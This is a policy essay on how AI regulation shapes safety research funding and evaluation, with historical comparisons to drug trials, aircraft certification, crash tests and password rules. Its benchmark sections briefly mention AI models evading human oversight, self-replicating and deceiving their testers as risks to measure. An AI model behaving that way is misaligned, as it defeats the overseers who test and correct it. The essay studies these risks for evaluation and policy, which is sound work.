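In 2025 the AI Office sought bids for €9,080,000 of technical help in monitoring compliance with the AI Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due by 25 August 2025 (BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*).

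The Office split the work into six contracts, or lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists the budgets: €2 million for cyberattack risks, €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and €1.2 million each for manipulation and for "sociotechnical" risks such as discrimination. The remaining €1.08 million is for software to test AI agents.

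The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes similar tasks for the five risk lots. Contractors will hold workshops with the Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. They will write new evaluations, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and design a standard procedure and reporting template. They will also run red-teaming and uplift studies on request and brief the Office on new models, elicitation techniques and incidents.

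This work could fill some of the gaps that the Code leaves to providers. Tarn set its own threshold for biological uplift at 15 percentage points, and the Office now has little to compare that with. If the Office's contractors propose 10 points, Tarn will have to explain the difference.

The new evaluations will be private to the Commission, which will make it harder for developers to train their models on the questions but will also prevent other researchers from checking the tests or building on them. None of the listed tasks is to develop a way of making models safer, so a group with an idea for a better training method, or for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), would find little to bid for.

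Established safety groups won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, leads the consortium with SecureBio and SaferAI, and the work will take three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). GovAI and two other organisations are subcontractors. SecureBio (2026) describes this as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. The consultancy Technopolis Group, which had helped the Office prepare the Code, won the sociotechnical lot with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO. Their project runs to the end of 2028.

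The safety groups might not have won. In 2025 the procurement adviser who listed the budgets complained that safety groups were not applying for such contracts, and that the usual consultants won "by default". But the pool of experts is small, and SecureBio also reviews models for Anthropic, so it may help the Office set thresholds that one of its own clients will have to meet.

### What Britain funds

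Britain's AISI also pays outsiders to develop evaluations. In July 2025 its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), hired the research organisation Rethink Priorities UK to work on models' hacking abilities and autonomy. The contract is initially worth £2.5 million and can rise to £5 million, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). DSIT received 18 bids. It also commissioned a review of AISI's own risk assessment methods for about £64,000.

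The Alignment Project is larger and much less closely tied to testing. It funds alignment research, the study of how to build AI that follows human intent and remains under human control. AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and by February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries and that 60 of the applications won grants. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million (AISI's *The Alignment Project*), and the average is about £450,000.

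AISI describes three of the projects:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. One question is what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

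The AI Act, the Code and the American state laws do not require any of this work, although a provider might one day use the results as safeguards. Britain's AISI has no law on advanced AI models to enforce, which may make it easier for the institute to fund research with no immediate regulatory use.

Companies also have reasons to pay for such research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company says it wants to support ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans, including research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working, and that its money does not influence which projects win. No regulator has asked OpenAI to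 support this research, so legal demand is not the only thing that determines where safety money goes.

### Research written to fit the Code

Some researchers now use the Code to decide what to measure. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well common benchmarks cover the model characteristics that the Code links to systemic risk. They list 13 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and nine propensities, or tendencies, such as hallucinating (stating false information as fact).

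The researchers read public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find out which benchmarks those companies use. They chose five, leaving out tests of pure coding or mathematics, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. A language model sorted the questions into the Code's categories, and the researchers checked its sorting against a sample of 597 questions that human experts had labelled.

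On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, which left about 7% for the other 20 categories. No question tested evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Prandi and colleagues conclude that current public benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a provider has assessed its risks.

That conclusion is sound, but the zeros depend partly on which benchmarks the researchers chose. Five of the six mainly test knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness, and the sixth tests social bias. Their survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic also use tests from SecureBio, but the study left those tests out. Question sets are a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The group that became METR had tested GPT-4 for this ability with practical tasks before the model's release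 in March 2023, so tests for some of the missing abilities already existed.

The question count is also misleading. MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, accounts for 115,700 of the questions. That equals the size of its full public download, including 99,842 extra training questions from other datasets. Developers normally report scores on MMLU's 14,042 test questions.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool built around the Code's four compulsory risks. Its Systemic Risk Index uses 1,188 items from 19 existing benchmarks to score 18 models from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. The index runs on AISI's Inspect software.

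The tool gives each model an item in three forms. The first is the original, which does not count towards the final score because it may have been in the model's training data. The second is a set of altered versions, for example with different wording or a follow-up asking the model to reconsider. The third puts the request in a simulated workplace with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to comply. If an item has no fixed answer, two language models grade the response.

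### How the scoring rule changes the result

Dashboard users can choose between two ways of combining these results. The average includes all the altered versions and simulated scenarios, while the worst-case score averages only the model's lowest result on each item. Every model's worst-case score is 14 to 37 points lower than its average.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
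| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | −14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | −36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | −22.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | −28.6 |

Llama and Gemma score almost the same on average, but Gemma is more than 14 points ahead in the worst case. A buyer worried about attackers who keep rewording a request would care about that gap.

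Part of the fall would occur even if every version of an item were equally hard. Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time to each of five versions, and the results are independent. Its average score would be 90, but its worst-case score would be only 59, because it would respond safely to all five versions 59% of the time (0.9^5). Adding versions would lower the worst-case score further, so these scores are comparable only if every model faces the same number of versions.

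The dashboard also has a slider that combines a model's safety score, *s*, with a separate measure of its general ability, *c*:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The user chooses the weight *w*, from 0 to 1. At 0 the result depends only on safety, and at 1 it depends only on ability, with more capable models scoring lower. For example, an invented model A has a safety score of 88 and an ability score of 55, while a less capable model B has scores of 72 and 20. At *w* = 0, A leads by 88 to 72. At *w* = 0.5, B leads by about 76 to 63. The order changes at a weight of about 0.26, and the Code does not specify which weight is right.

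The manipulation scores need particular caution. A human rater who checked 96 altered items judged that 83% still tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. In a survey of 21 users, 20 were confident that they knew what the score meant, but only 10 were confident that they knew what it did not represent.

Emmerson and colleagues say that the index does not measure legal compliance. It mainly tests how models respond to harmful requests, whereas the Code also requires testers to draw out a model's full ability. The Code clearly influenced the project, since the Code's four risks supply the headings, but researchers had already written the 19 benchmarks for other purposes. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, similarly organise existing tests under eight headings and link them to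 the AI Act and international standards. They say that testing the framework in practice is still an essential next step.

In these two projects, the law affected how researchers arranged and presented tests more than which tests existed. Such work can still be useful to a regulator, but an increase in papers citing the AI Act would not by itself show that research had changed direction.

### Does legally useful work crowd out other research?

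Critics of this trend can argue that regulation will draw scarce researchers away from other problems and towards compliance work, such as designing reporting templates. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluation and risk modelling but only "appropriate" safeguards, so a new test may sell sooner than a new training method. Even a perfect test for deception would only detect it, and developers would still need a way to make the model honest.

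Supporters can reply that regulation brings in new money and reveals gaps that researchers had neglected. They can add that the range of legally useful research keeps changing. For example, under the Code, testers are to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, so a reliable interpretability method for detecting deception could quickly become part of the state of the art.

Comparing how safety work divides between evaluation, interpretability, training methods and theory before and after the AI Act would show whether research topics changed, but the figures are hard to find. The closest baseline comes from Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, who in 2024 classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. They found few or no papers on model organisms of misalignment, safety by design, or the safety of several AI systems interacting,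 and did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study these subjects.

Regulation did not cause those gaps, because the study covers a period before the Act's duties applied. Public bodies may be helping to close two of them. The Code lists model organisms among its examples of evaluation methods, and AISI is funding LawZero's attempt to design a safer kind of system.

The sums also suggest that the AI Office has displaced little other work so far:

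| Funding | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office tender | €9.08 million | Risk models and evaluations |
| DSIT contract with Rethink Priorities | Up to £5 million | Evaluations of hacking and autonomy |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Alignment research, including theory |

The first two come to roughly £13 million, about half the size of the Alignment Project. If the AI Office's lots all last three years and a researcher costs €120,000 a year, the tender pays for about 25 people. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, so even if all 25 came from other safety work, the tender would employ about 4% of them.

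The table leaves out AISI's own staff, who do a lot of evaluation, so it understates how much public money goes to testing. But AISI was set up without a law to enforce, so its spending is weak evidence of how regulation affects research.

The EU tender probably brings new money to the field, since the Digital Europe Programme would have been unlikely to spend it on interpretability or theory otherwise. But many of the people working on it, such as those at FAR.AI and SecureBio, already worked on AI safety, and hiring replacements with the same skills takes time. The tender is therefore more likely to crowd out other safety research by taking its staff than by taking its funding.

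Evaluation was also growing before the laws applied. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents in November 2023. Anthropic offered to fund outside evaluations in July 2024, a month before the AI Act entered into force and 13 months before its duties for general-purpose models began. Some funders may have anticipated regulation, but they also had reason to pay for tests simply because models were becoming capable enough to be dangerous.

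There is better evidence for the worry that the funding may not last. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August, AISI said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grants. There is no sign that the money went to evaluation instead. But the AI Office will need evaluations for as long as it enforces the Act, while the British government has no legal duty to keep funding alignment theory.

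## Medicines, aircraft and cars: rules that made research methods routine

Rules on advanced AI are only a few years old, so nobody knows whether they will change testing permanently. Governments have regulated medicines, aircraft and cars for much longer. Companies in these industries now routinely use methods that began in research: controlled clinical trials, calculations of how likely aircraft systems are to fail, and crash tests with dummies.

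### Medicines: from testimonials to trials

A controlled trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who don't. Assigning the treatment at random prevents doctors from giving it mainly to their healthier patients. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill used this design to test streptomycin, an antibiotic, against tuberculosis. Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, which made it easier to justify leaving some patients without it. Results published in 1948 showed that 4 of the 55 patients who received streptomycin died within six months, compared with 14 of the 52 who did not.

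Controlled trials spread slowly. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* cites a 1951 estimate that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. American law gave companies little reason to include one. From 1938, companies had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA did not respond within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

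William Goodrich, a former chief counsel of the FDA, recalled that drug companies handed out samples to doctors and submitted the doctors' replies as evidence. A typical reply was "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." In Senate hearings on the drug industry, which began in 1958, the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find".

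Reform stalled until the thalidomide disaster. In 1961 doctors discovered that this sedative, popular in Europe, caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up its approval in the United States, but the company had already sent samples to thousands of American doctors. In October 1962 Congress unanimously passed drug amendments. Their most important new requirement was that drugs had to work, even though thalidomide was a failure of safety.

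### The wording of 1962 and 1970

U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) requires the government to refuse a new drug if there is "a lack of substantial evidence" that it has the effect its maker claims. The act defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has that effect.

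"Substantial evidence" is a fairly low standard in American law, and a new drug did not have to be better than existing ones. The phrase about investigations, a last-minute compromise, was much more demanding. Junod notes that the industry did not fully see how important it was, but a government lawyer immediately said that it "gives us all kinds of power".

The amendments also ended automatic approval after 60 days and let the government withdraw approvals. One ground for withdrawal was that "tests by new methods" had undermined the evidence of a drug's safety, so Congress allowed for better methods from the start.

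The act did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled", and for several years companies learned what the FDA wanted mainly from its rejection letters. Regulations in May 1970 set out four acceptable comparisons: with no treatment, with a placebo (a dummy pill), with another active treatment, or with records of earlier patients. Uncontrolled studies no longer counted as evidence that a drug worked. Of the four comparisons, the one with a placebo, in a randomised trial, became the usual standard.

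### The review of older drugs

The requirement to show effectiveness also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess them, and thirty expert panels did so. The review covered about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claimed uses, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*.

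The panels rated about 15% of the claims ineffective and another 35% only "possibly effective". The FDA then had to decide which products could stay on sale. By 1984, it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 (31%) not effective, with 167 still undecided.

Removing a drug was difficult because its maker could ask for a formal hearing, and the FDA could not hold thousands of them. The agency therefore decided to grant a hearing only if a company could point to suitable controlled studies. By the end of 1971 it had rejected dozens of requests and granted none. Manufacturers challenged the rules in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970) and lost.

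The Supreme Court largely supported the FDA in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), a case about the drug Lutrexin. It held that the agency could refuse a hearing when a company's evidence clearly fell short, and called doctors' impressions of a drug, however sincere, "treacherous". But it decided that Lutrexin's maker had submitted enough evidence to deserve a hearing. On the same day, the Court ruled against the maker of a citrus-based drug, who had submitted no controlled studies.

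These cases show why precise wording matters for enforcement. The court in *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration* explained that the FDA can refuse a hearing only if its regulations are precise enough to show from the papers alone that the evidence falls short. The word "adequate" alone would probably have been too imprecise, but a rule against uncontrolled studies was precise enough.

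The review took far longer than planned. In 2026 the FDA closed one of the last proceedings by deciding there was no substantial evidence that certain hormone combinations sold for menopause symptoms were effective, according to Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026). RAPS's *FDA Looks to Surge Approach* adds that the review never reached some older products.

### Did the law change drug testing, and at what cost?

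Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, described most of the older studies as "inadequate beyond belief". Many had no written protocol, and almost none had a statistical plan. In later trials, companies increasingly specified in advance what they would measure and how they would analyse it.

Other factors also encouraged this change. American funding for medical and scientific research grew from $161 million in 1950 to more than $2.5 billion in 1968, and statisticians were gaining influence over how researchers designed trials. But drug companies could have adopted Hill's method in the 14 years between his trial and the amendments, and few of their studies from that period met the 1970 standard. The law therefore probably caused much of the change in companies' practice.

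In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that under the amendments, patients had lost more from missing treatments than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. He reported that companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, and he attributed the fall to the amendments.

One reply is that the number of new drugs had started falling before the 1962 amendments, so they may not explain the whole decline. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, which had much looser rules in the 1960s. Over the decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British figure shows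 what would have happened without the amendments, the amendments roughly halved American research productivity, which is a serious loss but much smaller than the whole decline.

Another reply is that some of the missing drugs would not have worked. Peltzman thought doctors had already been good at avoiding useless drugs, because sales of a bad drug would soon fall. The review of older drugs is evidence against this. Nearly a third of the products it covered lacked good evidence that they worked, and many had been on sale for over a decade.

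In the mid-1970s, complaints that new medicines reached American patients late made FDA officials more willing to meet companies before the final stage of testing. A company could then find out that its planned trial was inadequate before paying for it.

### Aircraft: one failure in a billion flight hours

Aircraft engineers estimate the risk of accidents by combining the probabilities of smaller failures. One common method, fault tree analysis, starts with an accident and works backwards to every combination of failures that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for an American nuclear missile.

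Aviation regulators turned this kind of analysis into a duty. The best-known target comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s, which FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recounts. (The Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, certifies American aircraft.) British officials derived the target as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. Faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so the target for all such faults together was one in 10 million hours.
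3. Calculating the combined risk for a whole aircraft was impractical, so the officials assumed that it had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures.
4. They divided the target equally among these, which gave one in a billion hours for each.

The number 100 was a convenient assumption, but the result is still in use. The FAA first adopted the approach in a circular of 1982, *AC 25.1309-1*, because aircraft had become so complex that engineers could no longer always judge the effects of a failure from tests and experience. The current targets depend on how bad the failure would be:

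| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

No manufacturer could confirm the last target by flying. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 333 years to reach a billion hours. The manufacturer has to calculate the probability instead, and the result depends on its assumptions.

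The most important assumption is usually that failures are independent. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps and needs at least one to work, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if a single leak could disable both pumps, and such leaks happen once in a million hours, the risk is about 10,000 times higher. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, and more than 100 people died.

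The FAA therefore does not accept a low calculated probability of failure on its own. An aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. Manufacturers must also justify their data and assumptions, and the calculation is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

The rules have sometimes lagged behind the industry. Hidden faults are particularly dangerous because the crew may not discover that a backup system is broken until they need it. Manufacturers already inspected for such faults, but the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) says earlier regulations did not require these inspections. In 2010, an expert group recommended consistent rules on hidden faults. European regulators adopted them in 2020 and the FAA in 2024.

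### Software tests: five instead of sixteen

Aviation regulators judge software by how carefully the manufacturer wrote and tested it. Engineers cannot calculate a failure rate for software as they can for a pump, because software does not wear out. A mistake in a program recurs whenever the same situation arises. From 1992, the main guidance was DO-178B, which the industry body RTCA published and the FAA accepted as a way to obtain approval.

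For the most critical software, DO-178B requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a point where the program chooses what to do, and a condition is one of the true-or-false values it uses to choose. Under MC/DC, testers must show that each condition can by itself change the decision's outcome.

For example, ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing to help the aircraft stop. Suppose they should rise only if the left or right wheels are on the ground, the throttles are idle and the pilot has armed the spoilers. These four conditions have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations, but five tests are enough for MC/DC:

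| Test | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Throttles idle | Spoilers armed | Should spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the left wheels, so together they show that the left wheels matter. Tests 2 and 3 do the same for the right wheels, tests 1 and 4 for the throttles, and tests 1 and 5 for arming.

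A decision with *n* separate conditions has 2^*n* combinations of true and false values, but MC/DC generally needs a minimum of *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) report in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that aircraft software has included decisions with 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second, whereas MC/DC could need only 37 tests.

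None of the five spoiler tests has both sets of wheels on the ground. If a programmer had mistakenly written "exactly one set of wheels", the program would pass all five tests and then fail to raise the spoilers after a normal landing. DO-178B reduces this danger by requiring engineers to write tests from the software's requirements first, and those tests would surely include a normal landing. Engineers then use MC/DC to find parts of the program that the tests missed.

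*A practical approach to modified condition/decision coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen, 2001) describes a survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. This suggests that companies adopted the method because regulation required it, since they would hardly have chosen one they considered so expensive.

At first, little public evidence showed whether the method was worth the effort. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tried it on about 6,000 lines of code that controlled a scientific satellite. The extra tests found important errors that ordinary testing had missed, and took about 40% of the total testing time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one program and was published eight years after DO-178B. Regulators have kept the requirement, and Lee and Nam (2025), in *An Efficient Algorithm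 for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases*, call the method mandatory for safety-critical software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, so better test coverage of its code would probably not have prevented the crashes.

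Boeing's mistake came earlier, when it rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out the design, because MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and the rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption. According to the House transportation committee's report *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA.

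The FAA was poorly placed to notice. It has long delegated much of its checking to manufacturers' employees, partly because it could not hire enough engineers to do it all. A 2019 review by American and foreign regulators found that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need.

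Delegation can work, and flying became far safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. But a regulator that delegates needs enough knowledge to decide which of the company's assumptions to check. On the 737 MAX, a specialist who asked for evidence of pilots' reaction times would have been more useful than someone who rechecked the failure calculations.

Congress responded with a law in 2020. As the law instructed, the FAA now emphasises that manufacturers must clearly document certain failures and how quickly pilots respond to them. Manufacturers should consult pilots and other specialists, use simulators where necessary, and consider what would happen if the crew did not react as expected. The FAA asks for these steps instead of a probability of pilot error because it considers such estimates unfeasible.

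### Cars: from injury research to star ratings

Crash testing grew out of research on how much force a human body can survive. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an aircraft collision in 1917, studied people who survived falls from great heights. He concluded in 1942 that survival depended heavily on how the force spread over the body and over time. Researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit later used cadavers, animals and volunteers to measure how much force the head and chest could withstand.

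Engineers used these results to build dummies and interpret their readings. One common measure, the head injury criterion (HIC), combines the strength and duration of a blow:

HIC = *t* × *a*^2.5

Here *t* is a period in seconds and *a* is the head's average acceleration during it, in multiples of gravity. Testers choose the period that gives the highest score. An average of 60 g for 0.015 seconds scores about 418, and 80 g for the same time scores about 859, so a third more acceleration roughly doubles the score. The current American limit for an average-sized man is 700.

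Congress created federal safety standards for cars in 1966 and required them to be "stated in objective terms". In 1972 a federal court sided with Chrysler and other carmakers in a dispute about whether a crash test met this requirement, because the government had not specified the dummy precisely enough for two laboratories to get the same result. The government responded by adopting a detailed design based on a General Motors dummy. After more political and legal disputes, it phased in a compulsory frontal crash test from the 1987 model year.

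The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also began publishing crash results for consumers in 1979 and introduced star ratings in 1993. It ran these tests at 35 miles per hour, compared with 30 for the test required by law. The faster crash involves 36% more energy, so a car could meet the legal standard and still get a poor rating.

### Did the crash tests save lives?

American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 1.1 in 2019, but crash tests were only one of the reasons. The rate had been falling for decades before 1966, and roads, emergency care and attitudes to drunk driving have all changed since. NHTSA's Charles Kahane estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 600,000 American lives since 1960. Seat belts, which depend on people wearing them, accounted for more than half of those lives.

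Comparisons between cars are more useful for judging whether the test predicts deaths on the road. In *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (1994), Kahane studied real crashes between cars that had done well in the test and cars that had done poorly. Belted drivers in the cars that did better were 20 to 25% less likely to die, after he adjusted for the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex.

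Carmakers clearly design for such tests, sometimes too narrowly. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their cars and scores rose. But when the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, only one did equally well. This is strong evidence that the test caused the improvement, since few other causes would improve only one side of a car.

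### The average man

For decades, the standard dummy for frontal tests represented an average American man, about 175 centimetres tall and weighing 78 kilograms. Early airbag rules required carmakers to protect this dummy in a 30-mile-per-hour crash even when it wore no seat belt, so carmakers fitted airbags that inflated with great force. These airbags saved thousands of people, but between 1990 and 2008 they killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children or short adults sitting close to the airbag.

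NHTSA allowed weaker airbags in 1997. In 2000 it adopted rules that added crash-test dummies representing a small woman, an infant and children aged three and six. Nearly all the deaths caused by airbags involved older designs.

Women still faced a higher risk of injury. *Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Dipan Bose, Maria Segui-Gomez and Jeff Crandall, 2011) found that the odds of severe injury were 47% higher for belted women drivers than for belted men in comparable crashes. The crash-test dummy may not explain the whole difference, because men and women differ physically and tend to drive different cars. NHTSA has found that women's extra risk of death is much smaller in recent models.

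The small female dummy was largely a scaled-down male dummy, and at about 150 centimetres and 49 kilograms, it was smaller than roughly 95% of American women. In November 2025 the US government presented a new design based on female anatomy. Researchers had known for decades that women's bodies respond differently in crashes, but carmakers had little reason to act on this while the legal tests did not account for it.

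### Why these methods lasted

In most of these cases, researchers or engineers had shown that the method worked before the government required it. Hill's trial came 14 years before the drug amendments, and General Motors had built its dummy before the government adopted the design. MC/DC is a partial exception because there was little public evidence that it worked, which may be why the industry argued about its cost for so long. AI evaluations are more like MC/DC, since nobody has yet shown that a low score on a test for dangerous abilities reliably predicts less harm.

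The harm was also easy to count. Investigators could identify the people airbags had killed, trace the deaths to the force of inflation and change the test. Officials could not correct a bad test for biological misuse in the same way, because they might never see an attack that the test had failed to predict.

Regulators needed staff who could judge the evidence, but did not necessarily need them from the start. Junod writes that researchers elsewhere in government knew more about good trials than the FDA did in the early 1960s. FDA staff learned much of what they needed from the review of older drugs, in which they published hundreds of critiques of companies' studies. The EU's AI Office could build expertise similarly by critiquing the Model Reports it receives, although publishing those critiques would be harder because the reports are confidential.

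Finally, regulators could keep a product off the market or force the company to fix it. The FDA and FAA must approve a new drug or aircraft design before companies can sell it. American carmakers certify their own cars, but NHTSA buys cars from dealers, tests them and can order a recall. The EU's approach to AI models is closer to the American system for cars, because developers can release a model without prior approval and the regulator can intervene later. However, a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot get the copies back to fix them, as a carmaker can with recalled cars.

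## Password rules, payment-card audits and bank risk models: rules that outlived their methods

Most of the rules on medicines, aircraft and cars spread methods that already worked. Rules on passwords, payment cards and bank risk models instead kept weak methods in use for years, partly because organisations had built software, contracts and audit forms around them.

### Passwords: a rough estimate becomes a requirement

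In June 2004 NIST published guidance for federal agencies on checking the identity of people who log in to their systems. In the appendix on passwords, NIST manager Bill Burr estimated how hard a password is to guess, measured in bits of entropy. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed.

A random password is easy to score, but people don't choose at random. Burr therefore started from experiments by the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had asked people to guess the next letter in a piece of English text. NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* gives these values for a password that somebody has made up:

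- 4 bits for the first character, 2 bits for each of the next seven, and less for later ones;
- a bonus of 6 bits if the system requires capital letters and non-alphabetic characters;
- up to 6 more bits if the system rejects common words.

An eight-character password scores 4 + (7 × 2) = 18 bits, or 30 with both bonuses. The six-bit bonus for capitals and symbols implies that they make a password 2^6 = 64 times harder to guess.

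No measurement supported that figure. The appendix states that NIST had little data on the passwords people choose under particular rules, and describes its method as a "very rough rule of thumb". It also predicts that people will put the capital at the start and the symbol at the end. The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong* reports that Burr looked for data, found none and was under pressure to finish.

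Government agencies and companies adopted the requirement for mixed characters without the caveats. Many also made people change their passwords every few months. *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) attributes a 90-day rule to Burr's appendix, but the appendix contains no such rule, and people in its worked examples change their passwords every two or ten years. Forced changes were already common when the appendix appeared, and the US Defense Department had published a guideline on managing passwords in 1985. When cracking a password took months of computing, changing it every month could defeat the attack.

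### A test of forced changes

Forced changes are also meant to lock out an intruder who already knows the password. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) was the first large test of whether this works. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill made its staff and students choose a new password every three months, with at least eight characters including a letter, a digit and a symbol. It gave the researchers 51,141 passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, as hashes, the scrambled form in which computers store passwords.

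The researchers cracked 31,075 of these and analysed the 7,752 accounts for which they knew a password that the user had later replaced. They wrote a program that tried small changes to the old password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", doubling an exclamation mark or moving the digits to the front. They trained it on four-fifths of the accounts to choose which changes to try first, and tested it on the rest.

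The program applied up to three changes in a row, drawn from 534 kinds, and found a later password in 41% of accounts, taking less than 3 seconds on average for each password it found. An intruder who has to type guesses into a login page gets only a few attempts, so the researchers also tried a shorter list of the 50 most successful changes. With this list, the program found a later password in 17% of accounts, in fewer than five guesses on average.

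The sample leaves out accounts whose passwords the researchers could not crack, and people who choose strong passwords may change them more thoroughly. But even if the program had failed on every omitted account, it would have succeeded on about 31% of all the accounts (0.41 × 7,752 / 10,374).

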